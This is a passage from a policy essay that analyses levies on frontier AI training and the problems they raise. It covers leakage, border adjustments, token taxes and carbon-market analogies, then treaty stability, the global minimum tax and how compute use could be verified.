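Safety research is also hard to distinguish from capability research. Arbel calls this the most serious objection, and notes that scores on many safety tests rise simply because models become more capable. The definition of safety research can also be very broad. ARI lists eight qualifying areas, including alignment, data privacy and AI governance. Arbel argues that developers already have strong incentives to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense. This only partly answers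 the objection, because a developer could collect the subsidy by relabelling work it would have done anyway. At a 25 percent subsidy rate, relabelling $1 billion of research would bring in $250 million.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer much more safety-conscious than its rival often makes a disaster less likely, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. Frontier developers differ in their safety practices, but perhaps not by enough for a selective credit to help.

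Unlike the research credit, the credit for customers can influence foreign developers. In Arbel's hypothetical example, a business gets a 10 percent tax credit on tokens from a certified model, wherever the developer is based. American incentives for efficient appliances led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products, and a credit in a large AI market might lead foreign developers to do the same. The credit would affect only models that developers want to sell in that market, and it would work only if certifiers could test for the dangers that matter.

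### A charge on foreign models sold at home

Under a border adjustment, foreign developers pay the same levy on sales in the home market that domestic developers pay on training. Suppose there are two markets, one at home and one abroad, each the size of the single market in the earlier examples. For simplicity, this comparison leaves out safety work and uses a levy of $3 million a unit.

| Policy | Home developer's sales at home | Home developer's sales abroad | Foreign developer's total sales | Total units |
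|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Levy on the home developer | 2 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Levy and border adjustment | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Levy, border adjustment and refund on exports | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 |

The border adjustment restores equal competition at home, where each developer sells 3 units. It does nothing in the foreign market, where the home developer still pays the levy and its rival does not. A refund on exports removes that disadvantage, but it raises total training back up from 13 units to 14. If every unit adds to a global risk, the refund undoes a third of the reduction.

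Ranking the three designs by leakage alone would give the wrong order. Leakage is one half with the levy alone and zero with the border adjustment. With the refund it falls to −1, because the foreign developer cuts training as much as the home developer does, but total training falls by less than it does without the refund. A government that wants to limit a global danger should compare the designs by how much they reduce total training.

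Applying this to AI is harder than the table suggests, because one training run serves every market. If a Chinese developer makes a quarter of its sales in the United States, and its run does $3.4 billion of harm to Americans, a charge in proportion to those sales collects $850 million. A charge for the full $3.4 billion may lead the developer to stop selling there. Americans would then lose the product but still face the danger, since the run has already happened or will go ahead for other customers.

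Downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, escape the charge almost entirely. An American company can run one on its own chips, so there is no import and often no sale. A government could charge cloud companies that host these models, but it could not easily charge a business that runs one in its own building. If the charge made paid services less profitable, foreign developers would have another reason to publish their weights and earn money some other way.

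### A charge on tokens where customers use them

A token tax can apply wherever a developer keeps its servers. In *Position*, a paper on enforcing such taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose adding a percentage to the provider's bill. The government of the country where customers use the tokens would collect the tax. Cloud companies would first check the token counts from the outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model.

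A levy collected where AI is used, rather than where the provider is based, treats American and Chinese services alike and leaves exports untaxed without any refund. This answers a common objection. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) describes the reaction to investor Mark Cuban's suggestion of a federal per-token charge on providers. The critic Dave Friedman replied that taxing domestic providers in effect subsidizes foreign ones, which is true when the tax falls on companies based at home. A levy on domestic use would still not cover models that customers host themselves, which Irwin and colleagues list as an open problem.

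However, a token tax does not charge developers for the risk of training. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing near the customer when harm grows with use, and near the source when harm comes from production and is hard to reverse. The harm from frontier training is mostly of the second kind. Irwin and colleagues count token taxes' low risk to innovation as an advantage, and rate a tax on training and computing operations as high risk. That low risk is useful in a tax meant to raise revenue, but it is a defect in a safety levy, which is meant to make developers pay for the risk of training.

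A government could try to recover the training charge by taxing tokens. If customers used a quadrillion tokens of a model over its lifetime, $3.4 billion of harm would come to $3.40 per million tokens. But the government would have to guess total use in advance. Friedman estimates that the price of a token falls about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed tax could soon be many times the price. Providers also decide how to split text into tokens, so they could reduce the tax by making each token longer. And once a model exists, the tax discourages uses that may add no danger. A token tax is better suited to harms that grow with use, such as fraud or help with hacking, and a government could charge for those on top of a levy on training.

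### Europe's experience with carbon

The European Union has used both rebates and a border charge in its carbon market. The free permits it gives heavy industry work much like a rebate with a benchmark. According to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*, the free amount depends on the average emissions of the cleanest 10 percent of plants making the same product, and dirtier plants must buy permits for the rest of their emissions.

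The carbon border adjustment mechanism took effect on January 1, 2026, and is gradually replacing the free permits. It covers imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. The economists Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl simulated the change in a study for the Swedish research organisation SNS, and Haas (2026) reports their results in *EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances*.

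| | Neither measure | Free permits | Border charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 28.5% | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Fall in heavy industry's output, Europe outside Sweden | – | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Cost to real income, Europe outside Sweden | – | 0.25% | 0.17% |

A border charge and a rebate stop about the same amount of leakage. Industry loses twice as much output under the border charge, mainly because its exports lose their protection, but the wider economy does better. "Competitiveness" can therefore mean either the industry's output or the performance of the whole economy, and developers who ask for a rebate may be asking for the measure that costs their country more. Neither measure stops the leakage that runs through world energy markets.

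Politicians have been reluctant to end the free permits, which were due to expire in 2034. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to continue them until 2038 and to delay the full border charge accordingly, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). Companies that plan to invest in cutting emissions in Europe would get 80 percent of their free permits at once and the rest after making the investments. Governments and lawmakers still have to negotiate the proposal. Even in industry, most of the 27 people interviewed for CETEx's *Reforming Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (2026) did not think that extending free permits was a workable long-term answer, because it would badly weaken the carbon price.

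The problem of exports is still unsolved. The Commission has proposed a temporary fund to repay some of the carbon costs of goods that compete abroad with dirtier alternatives. *Export Carbon Leakage* (Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz, 2026), written for the German Environment Agency, compares four longer-term options and finds no clear winner. Direct refunds on exports protect industry well but do little to preserve the incentive to cut emissions unless the government attaches strict conditions. Paying for cleaner plants preserves that incentive best, but it costs more and takes longer to help.

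Their figures show that the effect of a refund depends heavily on the share of output a company exports. At €100 a ton of carbon dioxide, conventional steel bears €170 of carbon cost a ton. A plant that exported a fifth of its steel and received a full refund on those exports would get back an average of €34 for each ton it produced. An AI developer with half its sales abroad would get back half its levy, so the same refund would weaken a safety levy far more than it would weaken Europe's carbon price. A fixed refund, equal to the levy on the safest runs, would at least leave the developer a reason to make its own runs safer.

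Importers have also found ways around the border charge, or may soon. If steel carries a charge and washing machines do not, companies can import washing machines instead of steel. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* describes a provisional deal of December 1, 2026, that would add 417 such products from 2028. From July of that year, foreign sellers would have to cover the charge on goods they sell online, whatever the goods' value. The deal also targets "resource shuffling", in which a producer sends its cleanest goods to Europe and sells the dirty ones elsewhere.

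All of these have counterparts in AI. A foreign company could build an app on an uncharged model and sell only the app, and most AI services already reach customers online. Shuffling would be the worst problem. A foreign developer could offer Americans a model from a low-risk training run while it trained a far more dangerous one for use at home. Shuffling steel leaves the dirty plant's emissions unchanged, but in AI the uncharged run may pose most of the risk. A regulator would therefore have to base the charge on all of a developer's training, which would require information that a foreign government might refuse to give.

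Europe also reduces the charge for importers whose suppliers have paid a carbon price abroad. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* explains that importers can deduct only the net payment, after subtracting free permits, refunds and other compensation. If other countries adopted similar rules for AI, a rebate at home would increase what home developers owed abroad.

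Europe has shown that a large economy can write a border charge into law and collect the data for it. It is not yet clear whether the charge protects industry at a high carbon price, because it has operated for less than a year and the SNS figures come from a model.

### Fixed limits instead of charges

Governments could also avoid the discount by limiting danger directly. Ulph found that governments distort policy less under fixed standards. Boom summarises the longer line of research that led to this finding, on how companies behave under each kind of rule.

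In Ulph's 1992 model, two producers in different countries first invest in capital and then choose how much to make. Each overinvests to make the other produce less, and does so more under a pollution tax than under a ceiling on total emissions. A producer at its ceiling cannot easily expand when its rival cuts output, so it gains less from inducing that cut. If each government chooses between a tax and a ceiling before the producers move, both choosing ceilings is an equilibrium, and both industries earn more.

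Ulph's later work limits the result. A government may prefer taxes when many of the customers live in the producing countries, because overinvestment brings those customers more output at lower prices. Boom also describes a dynamic model by Feenstra in which producers who can easily replace the polluting input with capital invest more under ceilings than under taxes. In Boom's own model, producers cannot invest strategically, and governments prefer limits per unit of output to ceilings because they want their producers to sell more.

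For AI, a limit per unit might set a maximum risk for each training run but allow any number of runs. Only a ceiling, which would restrict the total risk from all of a developer's runs, stops a rival from expanding.

In the original two-developer model, without safety work, suppose each unit does $3 million of local harm. When both governments set levies for their own benefit, they charge $1.2 million per unit and each country gains $6.5 million. If each government instead sets a ceiling on its developer's training, loosening the ceiling at home no longer makes the foreign developer sell less, because that developer would like to sell 4.5 units and stays at its own limit. Each government then chooses a ceiling of 3 units, and each country gains $9 million, the same as if both had charged the full levy. At that ceiling, a permit for one more unit would be worth exactly $3 million to the developer.

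When the harm is global, the difference is even larger. Governments that set levies alone end up paying subsidies, and each country loses $10.1 million. With ceilings, each country again chooses 3 units and loses nothing.

Ceilings also have drawbacks. The regulator has to know what training is worth to the developer, and a ceiling that is too tight or too loose does not correct itself. A ceiling on total risk also depends on the same uncertain estimates as a levy on risk. The main drawback is that the advantage comes from the other country's ceiling. If only the home country has one and the harm is local, its best ceiling is still 3 units, but a permit is worth $1.5 million, the same as the discounted levy.

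## Could competing countries agree on a common levy?

When training endangers everyone, two rival countries are both better off if they both charge a levy than if neither does. But each country is better off charging nothing, whatever the other does, and no court can force a sovereign state to honor an agreement.

The threat of retaliation can sometimes sustain such an agreement. In the earlier two-developer example with global harm, each country breaks even if both charge $3 million a unit. Suppose the same choice recurs every year, and a government that discovers cheating abolishes its own levy for good. A country that cheats by charging nothing gains $4 million a year until it is discovered and loses $8 million a year afterwards. At a discount rate of 5 percent, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for about 22 years. The threat is much weaker in a race, because a developer that wins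 the prize during a few months of undetected cheating has little to fear from later retaliation.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties countries would keep without anyone to enforce them. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

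A chapter from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through one version of the theory with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any country cleans up is worth 10 to every country, and the cost of cleaning up one more unit rises steadily. If the countries used levies, each member of a three-country treaty would charge its polluters 30 a unit, the harm to all three members, while a country outside the treaty would charge 10, the harm to its own people.

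| Members | Levy in member countries | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Gain of all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 30 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 40 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country outside a three-country treaty gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out and the treaty never grows beyond three members. That treaty achieves only 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

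The treaty stays small because its members can punish a country that leaves only by cleaning up a little less themselves. When there are many countries, the harm to the one that leaves is smaller than what it saves by leaving. In another version of the model, many countries may sign, but only when full cooperation would be hardly better than each country acting alone. Barrett reached the same pessimistic conclusion about large groups in a second model, in which countries deal with each other repeatedly.

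Economists have since looked for ways to make treaties larger. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts that use payments between members, penalties, links to other issues, and rules that a treaty takes effect only once enough countries ratify it. Its model adds a cost for leaving, which can make a larger treaty stable. The paper cites Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States' exit from the Paris Agreement as examples of members leaving.

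### Two countries instead of ten

Frontier AI looks like a better case for a treaty than the climate does, because two countries dominate it. In the FAO's example with only two countries, both sign. Each gets 800 under the treaty, but a country that left would get 600, because a treaty needs at least two members.

But that calculation covers only a country that leaves openly. If one of the two stayed in and secretly cleaned up no more than an outsider would, it would get 1,000 and its partner 400. So with two countries, checking that they pay is harder than persuading them to sign. Checking is easier because only a handful of companies in each country train frontier models.

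Differences in population make agreement harder. In the model behind *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country gains by joining only if the other members together have no more than twice its population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so China would gain from a treaty between the two, but the United States would not. A levy that counted harm to both populations would be about five times what the United States would set if it counted only harm to its own people, but only about a quarter more than China would set on the same basis.

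The result depends on valuing every life equally. If governments valued lives in proportion to income, the United States would have about one and a half times as much at stake as China, and both countries would gain by joining. If lives are valued equally, China's gain would be more than three times the American loss, so China could in principle pay the United States to take part. The model also assumes that the cost of restraint grows with population, but American developers do most of the world's frontier training, which makes the treaty look even less attractive to the United States.

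A technological lead also makes it harder to agree on rates. If the levy rose steeply for runs beyond the current frontier, it would fall mostly on the leader while the follower caught up. A flat rate might preserve the gap, which the follower would resent. The follower also has to believe that the leader will keep paying once its lead grows.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a related promise, a possible US commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest find that such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. Penalties that seem large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Both problems apply to a levy treaty, but they are smaller if the follower expects to catch up, since the promise then has to last only until then.

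### A common rate or a minimum?

A common rate requires every government to charge the same levy, while a minimum rate allows governments to charge more but not less. A minimum is enough to stop undercutting, and a government that becomes more worried about the risk can raise its own levy without reopening the treaty.

Perhaps few governments would charge more than the agreed minimum. In the two-developer model with global harm, suppose the foreign country charges a minimum of $3 million a unit. The home government would charge more only if it put the harm to its own people above $9 million a unit, three times the figure in the example. Below that, it would stay at the minimum because of leakage and lost profit. A government has more reason to go higher if its country has several developers, or if foreign rivals cut back when its own developers do.

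Governments with different beliefs about risk will find it hard to agree on how high the minimum levy should be. Suppose a cautious government thinks each unit of training does $3 million of harm to its own people, while a sceptical government thinks it does $1 million of harm to its own. The table shows each country's gain, calculated from its own government's estimate.

| Levy in both countries ($ million) | Total units | Cautious country's gain ($ million) | Sceptical country's gain ($ million) |
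|---|---|---|---|
| Each sets its own | 8.8 | −15.5 | 8.5 |
| 4.5 (the sceptic's choice) | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 7.5 (the cautious country's choice) | 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

Both governments prefer any of the three agreed rates to acting alone, partly because foreign customers pay the higher prices. Even two governments that saw no danger would like a common levy of $3 million.

Sharing revenue can close the remaining gap. At a levy of $6 million, each government collects $12 million. If the cautious government gives $1 million of that to the sceptical one, both countries end up $500,000 better off than at the sceptic's preferred rate. This works even if the two governments disagree about the danger.

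Access to chips is another possible inducement, and China would probably value it more than cash. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, provided the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. But the chips would also make China better able to train in secret, or to expand if the treaty collapsed. Spreading deliveries over several years, and making each one conditional on China paying the levy, would limit what it could gain by leaving. American policy was moving the other way in November 2026. The Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips that month, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

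### The global minimum corporate tax

Governments already have one working minimum tax rate for companies that can move between countries. In 2021 more than 135 countries backed a plan to tax multinationals with revenue above €750 million at a rate of at least 15 percent wherever they operate. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* describes the plan's purpose as limiting tax competition and the shifting of profits to low-tax countries.

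The plan depends on a top-up rule. Suppose a multinational earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, which leaves it $10 million short of the minimum. That country can collect the $10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it, and if that country doesn't either, others where the group operates can. (The actual rules exempt some income tied to local staff and equipment.)

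A country that taxes below the global minimum gives up revenue without lowering companies' tax bills. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large tax windfalls. More than 60 countries had implemented the minimum tax by August 2026, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

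The United States pulled out of the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025, and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-ups to American companies. A year later, 147 countries and jurisdictions settled on a compromise, announced in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025). Vella and Jha explain in *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* that American groups are exempt from the top-ups that parent countries and third countries collect, but still subject to domestic top-ups. The US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* nevertheless presents the exemption as complete.

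Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026) reports that Ireland's bill to implement the OECD side-by-side agreement would exempt American groups starting January 1, 2026, but would still charge them Ireland's domestic top-up tax. Parliament was still considering the bill in late November. The agreement's members will review the arrangement in 2029, according to the Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026).

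A safety levy could have a similar top-up. If the minimum were $3 million a unit and a developer's own country charged $1 million, the countries where it sold its services would collect the other $2 million. The developer's government would have good reason to collect that $2 million itself. Like any border adjustment, the top-up would not cover models that customers download and run themselves.

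The American exemption would be far more damaging in AI. A corporate tax that misses some American profits still raises money from everyone else, but a levy that exempted American developers would miss most of the training it was meant to cover. Other countries could reasonably accept an exemption only if the United States charged its own developers at least as much. Under the tax compromise, a parent company's country must similarly meet minimum tax requirements to qualify.

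### The charge on shipping emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, came close to adopting the first global price on greenhouse gases. Under its draft rules, ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 percent of the industry's emissions, would pay for each ton they emitted above a limit that tightened over time. The money would go into a fund for cleaner fuels, cleaner ships, and help for developing countries.

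In April 2025, 63 countries voted for the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) draft carbon charge on shipping, and 16 oil producers voted against it. The IMO was due to adopt the draft in October, but the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and sanctions. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, reports that members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision. Even a vote to adopt might not have been enough, because countries with more than half the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

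In autumn 2026, observers thought that at least two thirds of countries still favoured central pricing and collection, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). But the fund remained one of the main things opponents objected to. Saudi Arabia wanted shipowners to invest in emissions-cutting projects instead of paying a charge. On December 4 the IMO's members again put off the decision, according to HeadTopics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year*. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) says the rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, so ships are unlikely to pay anything before 2028.

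Shipping had the advantage of being one industry with one regulator, and a charge on every large ship leaves little room for leakage. The plan stalled because one powerful country was willing to punish the plan's supporters, and that country would have much more to object to in a levy on AI training. The dispute over the fund also suggests that governments should let each country keep its own levy revenue, apart from agreed payments to reluctant partners. A treaty between two governments would at least not require winning over the dozens that abstain or change sides.

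### Penalties for staying out

Trade penalties can also strengthen an agreement. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike a border adjustment, this tariff is meant to make staying out expensive. In Nordhaus's simulations, a club without penalties collapses, while fairly small tariffs keep a large club together when the carbon price is modest, but high carbon prices are much harder to sustain.

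In the two-developer model, when both countries charge $3 million a unit, either can gain at most $4.5 million by leaving, so a larger penalty would keep it in. If both charge $4.5 million a unit, the maximum gain from leaving doubles to about $9 million. A club that starts with a low levy is therefore easier to hold together, though it also prevents less harm.

Nordhaus's plan would require changes to trade law, including a ban on retaliation against the club's tariffs. China and the United States could both retaliate even if the law banned it, so a club has little leverage over either. A club could work better on smaller countries that might host training to avoid the levy. If China and the United States agreed on a levy, they could refuse advanced chips to any country that charged a lower one, which would probably hurt that country more than a tariff would.

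### What inspectors would have to check

A treaty on a compute-based levy needs a way to establish how much compute each developer used, how much of it went into training, and whether the government quietly refunded the levy. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, starts from a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible, and everything above it needs checking. A levy also requires reasonably exact measurement, because every operation affects the bill.

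*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how cloud companies could calculate each customer's compute:

*compute = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips*.

Suppose 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40 percent of that speed for 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. They perform 10²⁷ operations in total. At the earlier rate of $3.40 per 10¹⁸ operations, the levy is $3.4 billion. If the developer reported 30 percent instead of 40, it would save $850 million. Auditors would compare the reported figure with billing records and logs, but there are no bills to check when a developer owns its data centres.

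Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Finding undeclared chips is harder, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory. They also warn that developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

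Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Electricity use reveals a large cluster, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish training from work such as climate simulation. Software can classify work fairly accurately when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their training. A levy that exempted safety research or depended on a run's assessed risk would require inspectors to learn even more.

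Countries could require developers to declare their work, then repeat samples of it in a data centre that both countries trust. Or they could record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes the second approach, but leaves it to other methods to detect undeclared chips and check whether the declared work complies with the rules.

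Harack and colleagues conclude that countries cannot verify rules on data centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They assume that training can be spread across many sites and that governments have secrets to protect, so verification might take less time to develop if these assumptions are too pessimistic. A levy might also tolerate cruder checks than a ban. If inspectors miss 5 percent of a developer's compute, the levy loses 5 percent of its revenue from that developer, but under a ban the compute they miss could be what the developer used for a forbidden training run.

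A government could charge the full levy and then refund it through cheap electricity, land, loans or research grants. Cameras and chip records cannot detect such a refund. In the Carnegie estimates, typical state tax incentives for one 100-megawatt American data centre are worth $338 million, about as much as the whole levy on a training run with a one-in-ten-million risk. Inspectors would have to distinguish support that predated the levy from support introduced in response to it.

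The minimum tax has run into the same problem. Its rules treat some refundable tax credits favourably, and Speck asks whether countries will now compete through incentives instead of rates. In September 2026 the tax's members published a procedure for reviewing each other's laws. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) says they also plan guidance on benefits that governments provide in connection with the tax. A levy treaty would need similar reviews from the start, but they would be harder to carry out because much government support for AI developers may come through military contracts that foreign reviewers cannot see.

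### What exists in December 2026

American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord does not price or limit training, though the auditors might eventually produce some of the evidence on risk needed to set a levy.

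The United States and China are also discussing safety practices. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in September to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Before their next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in control of them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American lead in AI had made Trump reluctant in September to add new guardrails.

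Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has announced talks on pricing or limiting training.

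They expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the G20 summit of large economies. The exchange of testing methods is the subject already on their agenda that is most useful for a levy, because two governments can hardly charge a common rate for risk until they have a common way to estimate it.
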